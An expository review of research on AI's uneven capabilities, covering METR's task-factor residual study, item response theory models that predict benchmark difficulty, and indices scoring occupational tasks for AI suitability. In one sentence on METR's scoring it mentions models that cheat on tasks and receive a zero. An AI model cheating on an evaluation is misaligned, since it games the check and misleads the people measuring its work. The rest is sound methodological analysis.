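The 2026 study split messiness into narrower properties and tested several explanations for AI's "capabilities spike", meaning that AI is much better at some kinds of task than others. The researcher ran GPT-5.4 in each HCAST and RE-Bench task's environment with the tools an agent would have, and told it to explore the files and any scoring code. The model then answered yes or no for about 25 factors. The table lists six of these factors and the explanations they relate to.

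| Explanation | Factor | Condition for a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Cheap check of a reasonable proxy | The agent can get a good estimate of its score as often as it likes |
| Verifiability | Diagnostic feedback | The agent sees error messages, test results or similar, beyond a bare score |
| Data abundance, developer targeting | Close to training distribution | The task probably resembles those that leading models trained on |
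| Data abundance | Only known approaches | The agent can succeed by combining methods it knows from training or finds in the materials provided |
| Decomposability | Short subtasks | The longest subtask takes an expert less than 5% of the total time |
| Decomposability | Easy handover | A series of experts could do the job, each working for a tenth of the time it would take one |

Other factors combined several answers. One was a version of Greenblatt's formula, which required a task to be pure software engineering, need no new ideas, and have results that take little effort to check. "Hill climbing" required results that take little effort to check, a score that moves in small steps, and little risk of having to abandon a half-finished solution.

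Suppose GPT-5.4 is rating an HCAST task in which an agent must work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a Python script to do it. The agent can easily check its work by running the script on the examples and counting the matches. The task needs no new ideas, so it fits Greenblatt's formula if GPT-5.4 considers it pure software engineering. However, it would not count as hill climbing if the final score is only pass or fail.

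The researcher next calculated how much harder the task was for AI than its length suggested. For task $i$ and model $m$, the residual is the predicted success rate minus the observed one:

$$r_{im}=\hat{p}_{im}-\bar{p}_{im}$$

People took 56 minutes over the data conversion task. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a five-hour horizon should succeed 81% of the time. If it succeeds in all six attempts, its residual is $0.81-1=-0.19$, so it did 19 points better than expected. The study averaged the residuals of four models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, 4.6). If the other three had residuals of −0.12, −0.15 and 0.10, the task's average would be −0.09. (All the success rates and horizons in this example are made up.)

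For each factor, the researcher compared tasks that had it with tasks that didn't, using three metrics:

1. The correlation between having the factor and the residual.
2. The difference in average residual between tasks with and without it.
3. How well the factor predicts whether AI did better or worse than expected, ignoring tasks where it did about as expected.

The researcher had used a small subset of tasks to choose the factors, the instructions to GPT-5.4 and the metrics, and had recorded in advance which factors seemed most promising. This limits the scope for trying many analyses and reporting the best. To account for the number of factors, the researcher then applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate of false positives by the number of tests. With 20 tests, it makes each interval about 1.7 times as wide. The correction is too strict when the factors overlap,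 as these do.

### The result

None of the three factors registered as most promising showed a clear effect. One covered tasks whose solutions take little effort to check and require no new ideas. Another covered tasks that an agent can solve either by hill climbing with known methods or by routine use of well-known ones. The estimated effects were small, with wide intervals, and one was opposite to the predicted direction.

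The wider set of factors did little better. The only significant result in the expected direction was for "only known approaches", which barely passed the significance threshold on one of the three metrics. Even without the Bonferroni correction, few factors were significant, and some of those had effects opposite to the expected direction.

This result is surprising if verifiability or decomposability has a large effect within software. The study tested each factor separately, without controlling for the others. When helpful properties tend to occur together, each should then appear to have a larger effect than it does, because its estimate includes some of the others' effects. Collinearity therefore can't explain the weak results unless the helpful properties tend to occur apart in this suite. This is possible, since a machine learning research task may give the agent an exact score but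 also demand new ideas.

### How much the null result rules out

The study could not test the training version of the verifiability explanation, because all of METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a company could in principle train a model on any of them. The factors measure whether the agent can check its own work during the task. Greenblatt suspects this matters more, so the weak result counts against his view more than against Wei's.

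The suite is narrow in other ways. METR (2026) notes that all its tasks are self-contained and that none involves a long exchange with a person. Developer targeting may not vary much either, and the study had no separate factor for it. *How to game the METR plot* says that most HCAST tasks lasting 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity challenges or machine learning engineering tasks, both areas where OpenAI has openly tried to improve performance.

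As a rough calculation, suppose there are 170 tasks, only 17 of them lack some property, and residuals have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of the difference is 7.7 points, so a 90% interval extends about 13 points on either side of the estimate, or 22 after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. The study would usually miss a real effect of 10 points, which is larger than the effect of one point of messiness. Many HCAST tasks are also variants of one another, which would widen the intervals further.

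Recent models may also do too well on the shorter tasks for an advantage to be detectable. The model in the example has a predicted success rate of 95% on a ten-minute task, so no property could raise its success rate more than 5 percentage points above the prediction. For a similar reason, the researcher left out the collection of tasks that take people only seconds, but HCAST itself includes tasks that take a few minutes.

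The ratings are another weakness. The researcher spot-checked GPT-5.4's answers and found them reasonable, but the checks were limited and some definitions were vague. For example, a rater might treat working out the rules in the data conversion task as a logic puzzle, and under the instructions, a task with an important element of that kind does not count as pure software engineering. Yes-or-no answers also hide differences of degree. Random rating mistakes would make every factor look weaker than it is.

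METR's scoring can also understate success rates, because a model that cheats gets a zero even on a task it could have solved honestly. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, which the shape of METR's curve doesn't allow for. This mostly distorts the results of older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it is probably a minor problem for the four newer models here.

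Subtracting the effect of human time may remove part of the effect being studied. Clear error messages help people as well as AI. If they halve the time people need, the curve already predicts a higher AI success rate, and the residual includes only the help AI gets beyond that. The same applies to familiar methods, which people also use faster. The file-name experiment shows the size of such shifts. With a slope of 0.6 and o1's horizon of 39 minutes, the curve predicts 60% success on the original task and 43% on the scrambled one, only because people slowed down. o1's success rate rose by only 16 points, but the task went from 26 points harder than expected to 7 points easier.

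The study therefore examines which properties help AI more than they help people. This is the right comparison for explaining why AI is unusually good at coding. But to know whether better tests would help an agent complete more work, you would need their total effect on the agent, including any benefit people would also get.

It is still odd that messiness predicted residuals in 2025 but narrower factors did not in 2026. The messiness score adds up 16 factors, which averages out some rating errors and captures the combined effect of many small difficulties that would be hard to detect one by one. The 2025 team also chose factors with the failures of existing models in mind, and those models failed more often, which left more room for differences. Applying the original messiness scores to the newer models would help separate these possibilities.

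### What the researcher still believes

The researcher still thinks that the spike is real and that some of it exists even in METR's suite. The null result was a moderate reason to doubt that simple, measurable properties can describe the spike. The spike may also be more obvious outside the suite, and METR's November 2026 update is some evidence for this. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations designed by models to be useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But these tasks probably also differ from coding in the ways the other candidate explanations describe, so the gap can't be used to distinguish between the explanations.

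After reading the records of many attempts, the researcher offers two guesses about what affects agents' performance on software tasks. The first is that agents do better on tasks close to their training data. Knowing which approach a problem needs helps, and knowing the details of how to carry it out helps more. The second is that agents do better when they can hill-climb, reaching a solution through a series of small improvements, although routine work doesn't require this. Hill-climbing tasks are probably common in training data too, but the researcher thinks they are also inherently easier. Both guesses are consistent with a weakness at coming up with new approaches, and with the result for "only known approaches", the one factor that reached significance in the expected direction. However, they are impressions from the same tasks that gave so little statistical signal.

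### Whether human time is enough

Forecasters who use time horizons have a related problem, because they need to know whether human time captures most of what makes a task hard. One way to write the condition is

$$\theta_i=f(\log t_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the task's true difficulty for AI and $\varepsilon_i$ is an error unrelated to any other property of the task. If this holds, human time is a sufficient measure of difficulty. A tidy two-hour problem and a vague one would then, on average, be equally hard for AI, and it wouldn't matter which kind a benchmark contained.

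The argument that human time falls short of this starts from the makeup of benchmarks, where most tasks at any given length are tidy because tidy tasks are easier to write and score. If vague tasks are harder for AI, the benchmark overstates the length of real tasks that AI can handle. Messiness predicted success after controlling for length, which supports this argument. The null result does little to weaken it, because a property can seem unimportant when few tasks in the suite lack it.

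Unexplained differences in task difficulty can distort a horizon even when they are random. According to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because its model treats every task as typical for its length. Hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy ones raise it, especially when the typical rate is high. The correction changes forecasts by no more than about a year, because it lowers all models' horizons by a similar factor.

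Sufficiency also depends on the set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian find that human time strongly predicts difficulty across METR's suite, despite the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. They see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same pattern. A plausible measure can also be insufficient. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark records what clients paid for each freelance software job, but the price was a poor predictor of how hard the job was for AI.

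One proposed remedy is to record several properties of each task, such as its value, the cost of the labor, and how much help people had to give an AI working on it. Researchers could then look at where prediction errors concentrate and add properties that explain them. The proposal's preferred single measure is the combined cost of human and AI labor. It is easier to collect than human time, because few people now want to spend days on a software task without AI, and it accounts for teamwork and differences in skill. Its main drawback is that AI labor keeps getting cheaper, so the same task would seem easier every year unless researchers kept separate sets of tasks priced at different dates.

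## Models that predict which benchmark tasks AI will fail

METR's residual analysis measured difficulty by how long people take, so it would have missed a property that slows people down as much as it hinders AI. Other researchers estimate each task's difficulty for AI from the record of which agents solved it, then look for properties that predict this difficulty. This method doesn't require timing human experts, so it can use thousands of tasks from public leaderboards.

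### Difficulty estimated from results

The first stage usually fits the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory. The probability that agent $i$ succeeds at task $j$ is

$$P(\text{success}_{ij})=\sigma(\theta_i-\beta_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the agent's ability, $\beta_j$ is the task's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's model. A task that even weak agents solve gets a low difficulty. An agent whose ability exceeds a task's difficulty by one unit has a 73% chance of solving it.

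The second stage is a regression that predicts difficulty from the task's properties:

$$\min_{w,b}\sum_j\big(\beta_j-w^\top f_j-b\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $f_j$ is the list of the task's scores, $w$ is the list of weights on those scores, and $b$ is a constant. The last term makes this a ridge regression by penalizing large weights, which reduces overfitting. To predict the result on a task that no agent has tried, researchers calculate its difficulty from its scores and the fitted weights, then put that difficulty into the first formula.

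### Fifteen ratings of coding tasks

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to four coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of reported problems in real Python projects, and SWE-bench Pro is a harder version with more varied projects. Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers command-line work. In GSO, an agent must make a program nearly as fast as an expert's optimized version without breaking it.

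The average fitted difficulty is −0.9 for SWE-bench Verified tasks and 2.9 for GSO tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has an ability of 3.3, so with typical software around it, it should solve an average SWE-bench Verified task more than 98% of the time and an average GSO task about 60% of the time. GPT-4o, with an ability of −2.7, should solve an average SWE-bench Verified task 14% of the time.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read each task's description, tests and correct solution, and rate the task on 12 properties. GPT-5.4 explored the files and rated three more. One of the 15 ratings, verification difficulty, runs from 1 (an obvious pass or fail) to 5 (rare edge cases or timing problems that are hard to reproduce). Two ratings are close to data abundance: how unusual the task is, and whether it is a common type of problem with known solutions. Others, such as how much of the codebase the agent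 must understand and how complex the fix is, are somewhat related to decomposability, but none of the 15 measures developer targeting.

Ge and colleagues report accuracy as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Their usual baseline ignores the tasks and predicts each agent's average success rate. The ceiling is the score of a Rasch model fitted to all the results, including the ones it predicts. For the last two rows of the table, they trained the regression only on the other three benchmarks.

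| Tasks to predict | Baseline | 15 ratings | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| SWE-bench Pro, unseen benchmark | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| GSO, unseen benchmark | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The ratings close about 54% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified, and about a third of it on the other three benchmarks. Accuracy is lower on unseen benchmarks, but the baseline falls even further, so part of the drop probably comes from having less information about the agents, whose abilities the method has to infer from their results on other benchmarks.

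The paper doesn't give the weights of the 15 ratings, so the contribution of verification difficulty is unknown. The researchers chose the 15 by hand from a pool of 28 because they worked well on all four benchmarks. This selection is weak evidence that verification difficulty helps. But the same model produced 12 of the ratings after reading the same material, and a fix that looks complicated will often look hard to verify too.

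The weights would also be hard to interpret, because ridge regression divides weight among correlated properties. Suppose that one property makes tasks harder, with a true slope of 1, and a second has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Both have a variance of 1, and the penalty $\lambda$ is half the number of tasks. In a large sample, the weights solve

$$1.5\,w_1+0.9\,w_2=1$$
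$$0.9\,w_1+1.5\,w_2=0.9$$

which gives $w_1\approx0.48$ and $w_2\approx0.31$. The irrelevant property gets almost two-thirds as much weight as the real cause, even though the researcher has measured both perfectly. This is a sensible compromise for prediction, since either property is a good guide to the other. But a large weight on verification difficulty wouldn't show that it makes tasks harder.

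### What a constant guess achieves

An AUC of 0.84 sounds impressive, but much of it comes from knowing which agents are good. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, explain why. If agent $a$ succeeded at task $t$ and agent $a'$ failed at task $t'$, the prediction ranks the two attempts correctly when the first has the larger gap between ability and predicted difficulty:

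$$\text{AUC}=P\big(\theta_a-\hat\beta_t>\theta_{a'}-\hat\beta_{t'}\big)$$

If every task gets the same predicted difficulty, the difficulties cancel and leave $P(\theta_a>\theta_{a'})$. This probability is high whenever successes come mostly from strong agents and failures mostly from weak ones.

A model that predicts success only from each agent's overall success rate, without any information about the tasks, can reach an AUC of 0.80. This happens, for example, when two agents try the same tasks and one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. The strong agent then produces 80% of the successes, and the weak agent produces 80% of the failures. If we pick one success and one failure at random, the success comes from the strong agent and the failure from the weak one in 64% of pairs. In another 32%, both come from the same agent, so the model scores them equally. Counting each tie as half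 gives an AUC of $0.64+0.16=0.80$.

In Krsteski and Meyer's data, a constant guess had an AUC of 0.715. Giving every task its benchmark's average difficulty raised the AUC to 0.806, although this method cannot distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

The 0.718 baseline on SWE-bench Verified is a constant guess of this kind, so only the increase to 0.840 reflects information about the tasks. Ge and colleagues report this baseline, and their ratings beat it on every benchmark. But comparing 0.840 with a coin toss greatly overstates how much the ratings explain.

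Krsteski and Meyer therefore judged their predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of difficulty matches the fitted order and about 0 if the two are unrelated. They collected results for 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, web navigation, cybersecurity and office work, and include METR's own tasks. They rescaled difficulty within each benchmark so that knowing which benchmarks are hard would not raise the correlation.

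Most of their predictors came from measuring the uncertainty of small language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a task's description and wrote some reasoning about it. At each position in this text, a smaller model then assigned a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The entropy of these probabilities is high when many continuations are plausible and low when one is nearly certain. The researchers expected harder tasks to produce a different pattern of uncertainty.

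Entropy from one small model gave a rank correlation of 0.193 on new tasks from known benchmarks. The full set of predictors, which added four more small models, the structure of the description and a numerical summary of the reasoning, reached 0.399. It reached 0.225 on benchmarks the regression was not trained on. Squaring these last two correlations shows that the full set accounts for about 16% of the variation in ranks on known benchmarks and 5% on unseen ones.

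More flexible methods did not solve the problem. In another test with slightly different settings, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored highest on known benchmarks at 0.475 but only 0.130 on unseen ones, presumably because it had learned patterns specific to each benchmark. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.451 on known benchmarks and 0.295 on unseen ones. Results also varied widely between the held-out benchmarks, so 0.225 is a poor guide to the method's performance on any particular new one.

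### The size and spread of a fix

When all results come from one agent, differences in ability between agents cannot inflate the AUC. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) studied 45,769 tasks that each required a single agent, based on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, to fix a problem in a software project. The agent made almost five attempts per task on average. It always succeeded on 50% of the tasks, always failed on 32%, and had mixed results on the rest.

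A model built from decision trees predicted whether the agent would succeed at least once, with an AUC of 0.863. A constant guess would have scored 0.5. The model used 54 features of the correct fix, the project's files, and the wording of the request, all of which a program can calculate without a language model's judgment.

| Features used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the request | 0.599 |
| Project | 0.839 |
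| Correct fix | 0.846 |
| Correct fix and project | 0.861 |
| All 54 | 0.863 |

The three most influential features were the number of lines the correct fix deletes, the number of separate places it changes, and the average distance between those places. Higher values of all three were associated with failure. Together they accounted for 29% of the features' total influence on the predictions, and the number of deleted lines alone had more than two and a half times the influence of the fourth most influential feature, the number of top-level folders in the project. The request's wording mattered more on tasks with an average predicted chance of success. On 70% of these, at least one feature of the request was among the five most influential, compared with 7% of the hardest tasks.

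Project features and fix features score almost the same separately and hardly any better together, so they must carry much of the same information. This is collinearity again, so nobody can divide the 0.861 into a part that the project explains and a part that the fix explains.

The project features may also predict success for reasons unrelated to size or layout. Al-Haque and Johnson split their data by task, with about 29 tasks per project, so most projects in the test data also appeared in the training data. A flexible model could use the 14 measurements of each project to identify it and learn how often the agent succeeds there. Logistic regression, which is less able to do this, had an AUC of only 0.750. The researchers see this gap as evidence that the features have nonlinear effects. They may be right, but testing on projects excluded from the training data would show how much of the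 gap comes from recognizing individual projects.

The agent may recognize some projects because, as the researchers point out, its underlying model trained on public code. If it does better on projects it saw often during training, an apparent effect of project size could really come from the amount of training data. The effect of scattered fixes is easier to believe, since the fix differs between tasks in the same project. That effect fits the idea that agents have trouble with work whose parts depend on one another, but it also fits the simpler idea that bigger changes offer more chances to make a mistake.

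### Stricter tests and faulty tests

A task's fitted difficulty depends on how strictly it is graded. When Shi and colleagues ran an agent on the roughly 6,000 command-line tasks that FACET had produced, it generally succeeded less often on tasks with broader test suites and longer instructions. The tasks have 23 tests each on average, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes all of them. The agent passed 89.4% of the individual tests, but only 20.9% of its completed attempts succeeded. Of the failed attempts, 54% failed just one or two tests.

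The number of tests per task would be enough to produce a pattern like this. An agent that passed each test independently with probability 0.894 would pass every test 57% of the time on a task with five tests and 8% of the time on one with 23. The real figure is higher than 8% because failures tend to occur in the same attempts. An agent can therefore score much lower on tasks with more tests for work of the same quality.

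This creates a problem for anyone who measures verifiability by how well tests cover a task. Thorough tests should provide a better training signal, but in a regression they may appear to make AI worse because weak tests pass work that stronger ones would reject. Longer instructions usually contain more requirements, which lead to more tests, so Shi and colleagues treat these properties as descriptions of hard tasks and don't claim that the number of tests causes the failures. Success also depends on much more than the number of tests. In their comparison with other datasets, the same agent succeeded on 83% of attempts in one dataset and 41% in another, although both average about six tests per task.

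Faulty tests can also make a task look hard. Krsteski and Meyer cite an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. The audit found serious defects in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. Agents succeeded only 9% of the time on one task whose description was missing information, and the task was 1.4 standard deviations harder than its features predicted. Another task, whose answer OpenAI suspected models had seen in training, was about 0.6 standard deviations easier than predicted. These two cases are only illustrations, but the Rasch model cannot separate a hard problem from a broken test or a memorized answer, because all three affect $\beta_j$.

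### Several kinds of difficulty

The Rasch model gives each task a single difficulty for all agents, which seriously limits its use for testing the effect of training on checkable tasks. If reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works as Wei and Karpathy believe, checkable tasks should have become easier for recent models relative to other tasks. The data behind *Agent Psychometrics* includes models from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a single difficulty averages over them. Researchers could instead estimate difficulties separately for models from before and after this kind of training, and check whether the verification rating predicts the change in difficulty.

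*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes ADeLe, a method that rates each question on a set of demand scales instead of giving it a single difficulty. A language model, GPT-4o in the main version, does the rating. Some scales cover abilities such as verbal comprehension and attention, some cover knowledge, and others cover what the researchers call extraneous demands, such as the amount of text and how hard it is to guess the answer. The researchers use the results of the model being tested on the rated questions to work out how high a demand of each kind it can meet. A separate predictor uses a new question's ratings to estimate whether that model will answer it correctly.

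Unlike a Rasch difficulty, ADeLe's ratings don't depend on which models researchers tested. They can also reveal confounds. Zhou and colleagues think the volume of text in the problems, among other things, confounds the results of two studies of reasoning in language models. The scale most relevant to the four candidate explanations is atypicality, which they connect with test questions that have leaked into training data. But the scales describe what a question demands of whoever answers it, not how easily someone could check the answer or how hard developers have worked on similar questions, so ADeLe does little to separate verifiability from targeting.

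### Why a good prediction may not identify a cause

Labeling tasks by field also hides large differences in success rates within a field. All of FACET's tasks are command-line work, but Shi and colleagues found success rates from 7% to 35% across the 20 most common skills in those tasks. The field's general advantages cannot explain this gap, though chance may explain some of it, because several of the rates are based on fairly few tasks.

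The tasks also differ in many ways at once. For example, the agent did better when the output was structured data than when it was a narrative document. An agent can probably check structured data more easily as it works, which would fit the verifiability explanation. But it may also have seen more such data in training, or the tests for documents may be stricter. A model that predicts success from the type of output would work equally well in all three cases.

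Ge and colleagues found that their predictions improved when the rater could read the tests and the correct solution as well as the problem description. For example, adding the solution raised the AUC on GSO from 0.728 to 0.774. They say they cannot tell whether such material creates the difficulty or only reveals difficulty already present in the description. They lean toward the first explanation and suggest testing this with counterfactual tasks, which are versions of a task that differ in one respect.

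METR came close to this when it scrambled file names, but it also made the question vaguer, so it changed two things at once. A cleaner experiment on verifiability could give every agent the same software bug. Some agents would also get a test that fails until they fix the bug, while others would get only a description with the same information. The researchers would grade all the agents with the same hidden tests. Any consistent difference in success would be an effect of having a test to run, because the bug, the project and the grading would all be the same.

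The effect of stricter grading is even easier to measure. Researchers could take attempts that agents have already made on FACET's tasks and grade them again with only five of the tests, chosen at random. The increase in the success rate would be entirely due to the grading.

Researchers could use counterfactual tasks to measure how much a test helps an agent while it works. But changing a task doesn't change the model's training, so these tasks couldn't show whether the agent is good at fixing bugs because developers rewarded it for passing tests, because it had read millions of bug fixes, or both.

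## Scoring the tasks of whole occupations

Coding benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, most of which a program can grade. Economists who study automation use task lists that cover the whole economy. The standard US list is O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation into short task statements. Survey respondents rate how important each task is to the job. According to *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), 17,951 of the 18,797 statements have a valid importance rating. The rated tasks span 894 occupations.

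O\*NET contains no information on AI, so researchers have to add the properties they care about. They usually have a language model rate the tasks because rating them by hand would cost too much.

### Rating what reinforcement learning could improve

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, estimated how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning. They call the result the RL Feasibility Index. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash read each task along with the occupation's title and first decided whether the task requires a physical body. This was true of 43.9% of tasks, which got a score of zero. Gemini gave each of the other 10,045 tasks eight ratings from 1 to 10, where 10 is ideal for reinforcement learning. The task's score is

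$$RL_i=\frac{\bar{S}_i-1}{9}\times 100$$

where $\bar{S}_i$ is the average of the eight ratings.

The same task statement can describe different work in different jobs. For a statistical assistant, preparing reports means formatting tables of numbers. For a chief sustainability officer, it means weighing qualitative evidence and the views of interested parties. The table shows how the two might score, using made-up ratings.

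| Rating | What a high score means | Assistant | Officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 8 | 3 |
| Simulability | Copying the work setting digitally is cheap | 9 | 4 |
| Observability | The relevant information is all in digital form | 8 | 4 |
| Variability | The task is much the same every time | 7 | 2 |
| Decision depth | The task needs few decisions in sequence | 7 | 4 |
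| Feedback density | The AI gets frequent, specific signals | 8 | 4 |
| Tool access | The AI can work through code or text commands | 9 | 7 |
| Output tangibility | There is a finished product to grade | 9 | 8 |

The assistant's ratings average 8.125, which gives a score of $(8.125-1)/9\times100\approx79$. The officer's ratings average 4.5, which gives a score of 39. The actual average for tasks that pass the physical test is 52.

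The formula takes an average, so a high rating can make up for a low one. A task that nobody could verify, rated 1 for verification and 10 for everything else, would score 87.5. It would score close to zero under the multiplicative formula in Karpathy's summary.

Tasks like this are rare, which limits how much the choice between averaging and multiplying matters. Seven of the eight ratings mostly rise and fall together. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink checked this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings that accounts for the most variation in them. The first component explains 69.0% of the variation and gives positive weight to all eight ratings. The second explains 13.2% and consists almost entirely of tool access. Verification correlates at 0.92 with feedback density, 0.82 with simulability and 0.68 with decision depth, but only 0.03 with tool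 access.

Some properties therefore remain hard to separate even in a list of tasks from the whole economy. In a regression, the correlation of 0.92 alone would give verification a variance inflation factor of $1/(1-0.92^2)\approx6.5$, making its standard error about 2.6 times as large as it would be with no correlation. The other six ratings would raise the factor further.

Some of the correlation may come from the rating method. Gemini gave all eight ratings in one response, after predicting which would be the lowest. The definitions also overlap, because the lowest scores for verification and output tangibility are both defined partly by the lack of a product to inspect. Collecting each rating in a separate session would show how much of the correlation remains.

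None of the eight ratings measures data abundance or developer targeting. The instructions told Gemini to assume a model that already has broad knowledge, so the ratings don't account for differences in pretraining data. The ratings capture decomposability only indirectly, through decision depth and feedback density.

### Agreement with earlier measures

The most widely cited earlier measure of AI exposure, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, is based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Across occupations, its main version has a correlation of 0.912 with the RL Feasibility Index. Much of this correlation arises because both measures give physical work low scores. Among tasks that pass the physical test, the correlation falls to 0.379. For the version that human annotators rated, it falls from 0.854 to −0.102.

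Microbiologists, musicians and chief executives have high exposure but low RL feasibility. The reverse is true of power plant operators, railroad conductors and air traffic controllers, who write little but whose work has clear outcomes and immediate feedback from instruments. With physical tasks excluded, the occupations with high exposure and low feasibility are mostly in research, engineering and writing, where a language model saves time but its output is hard to verify or the setting is hard to simulate. These occupations would be the most useful for testing whether verifiability matters, because the two measures lead to different predictions about them.

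### An index that includes data

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, rated data abundance directly. Three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored about 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four properties, with 2 the most favorable to automation:

1. Performance variance: how much trained professionals differ in productivity. Schaal's reasoning is that evolution has made nearly everyone good at old skills such as movement, so a skill that varies widely is probably recent and easier for a machine to match.
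2. Tacit knowledge: how much the task depends on experience and intuition that people find hard to put into words. A 2 means very little.
3. Data abundance: how many digital examples of the task exist.
4. Algorithmic gap: how much more efficient the human brain is at the task, as with physical or social skills. A 2 means it has almost no advantage.

The tacit knowledge score correlates negatively with the other three. Tasks with plenty of data and large differences between professionals therefore tend to need more experience, which puts AI at a disadvantage. A drawback of a single index is that averaging the four scores partly cancels them out.

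Schaal's index correlates at 0.72 with the measure from Eloundou and colleagues. Management is among the most exposed categories in his index, while chief executives fall below the median on the RL Feasibility Index. Schaal does not rate verifiability, so neither index can be used to compare verifiability with data abundance. His instructions to the models gave debugging software as an example of a task with abundant data, and he acknowledges that such examples may have influenced the scores.

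A third set of ratings comes from *Digitised workflows and a workforce segment overlooked by conventional AI exposure measures*, which used GPT-4.1-mini to rate 18,796 O\*NET tasks on five properties. These include how far a task divides into separate steps, and whether it needs little judgment and has clear, verifiable success criteria. The two ratings have a correlation of only −0.034 across 923 occupations, but this may be weak evidence about whether verifiable digital work is also easy to divide. The occupations include manual ones, and helpers to painters and plasterers get the maximum score for needing little judgment. The second rating also combines verifiability with legal accountability, and it is the least stable of the five. When the researchers reworded the instructions for 100 tasks, its old and new scores had a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.78 for the rating of separate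 steps.

### What happened when workers judged the output

All these ratings are predictions of how suitable tasks are for AI. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI did the tasks. The July 2026 revision of the study, first posted that April, covers 6,648 O\*NET tasks. GPT-4 had picked out tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and GPT-5 turned each into self-contained scenarios of about 150 words, of which the survey used one or two per task. Five models, from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each scenario in up to 700 words.

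People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9. The researchers did not tell them that AI had written the answers. A rating of 7 or more means that a manager would accept the answer without edits, and 60% of the 60,845 ratings were that high. The raters also estimated how long the task would take a person, $t$, which let the researchers fit

$$P(\text{accepted})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta\log_{10}t)$$

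The slope, $\beta$, was −0.27. If a task had a 60% success rate, a task taking ten times as long would have a success rate of about 53%. Mertens and colleagues got a slope of −1.08 from METR's data, which would lower the success rate from 60% to 34%.

The title likens a steep slope to a crashing wave, because a better model suddenly succeeds at tasks of a length that the previous one could not manage, and a shallow slope to a rising tide, because performance on short and long tasks improves together. The researchers think their slope is shallower mainly because METR's software tasks are more deterministic than most office work. Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the slope, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap.

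The format may also affect the slope. Mertens and colleagues note that the word limit could hurt AI performance on longer tasks, which would make the slope steeper. But reducing a week's work to a short scenario with all the necessary information also removes much of what makes the work hard, which could make the slope flatter.

Task length explains hardly any of the variation in whether workers accepted an answer. Other properties could explain much of the rest, but part of it comes from differences between raters. The same person rated all five answers to a scenario, so low acceptance could reflect either a hard scenario or a strict rater.

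Results also vary between job families, as these six of the 22 show. An asterisk marks slopes that differ significantly from zero.

| Job family | Accepted | Average length (hours) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 | 0.06 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 | −0.06 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 | −0.14* |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 | −0.28* |
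| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 | −0.29* |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | 0.07 |

Computer and mathematical work is below the overall average, which is surprising if coding is AI's great strength. Some of this is due to length. Based on the overall slope, the difference in average length between computing and office tasks would account for roughly 5 of the 8 points between them. The models also had to answer in text and couldn't run code or fix whatever failed a test, which is one of the main advantages of coding agents. People in different occupations may also have different standards. For example, a mechanic reading repair advice can't try it out and may accept a plausible answer that wouldn't work. The legal figure is less certain than the others because it comes from only 600 ratings.

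Newer models improved on older ones by similar amounts in most job families. If training on checkable tasks had driven the gains, they should have improved more in computing. This counts somewhat against the verifiability explanation, but only for short written answers. Job families are also a crude measure of how easy tasks are to check.

Mertens and colleagues analyzed task length, job family, model size and release date, but did not measure verifiability, data abundance or developer targeting. They suggest that the slope in each job family may reflect the extent to which longer tasks depend on chains of connected steps, which is close to decomposability. But they infer this dependence from the success rates, so it can't independently explain those rates.

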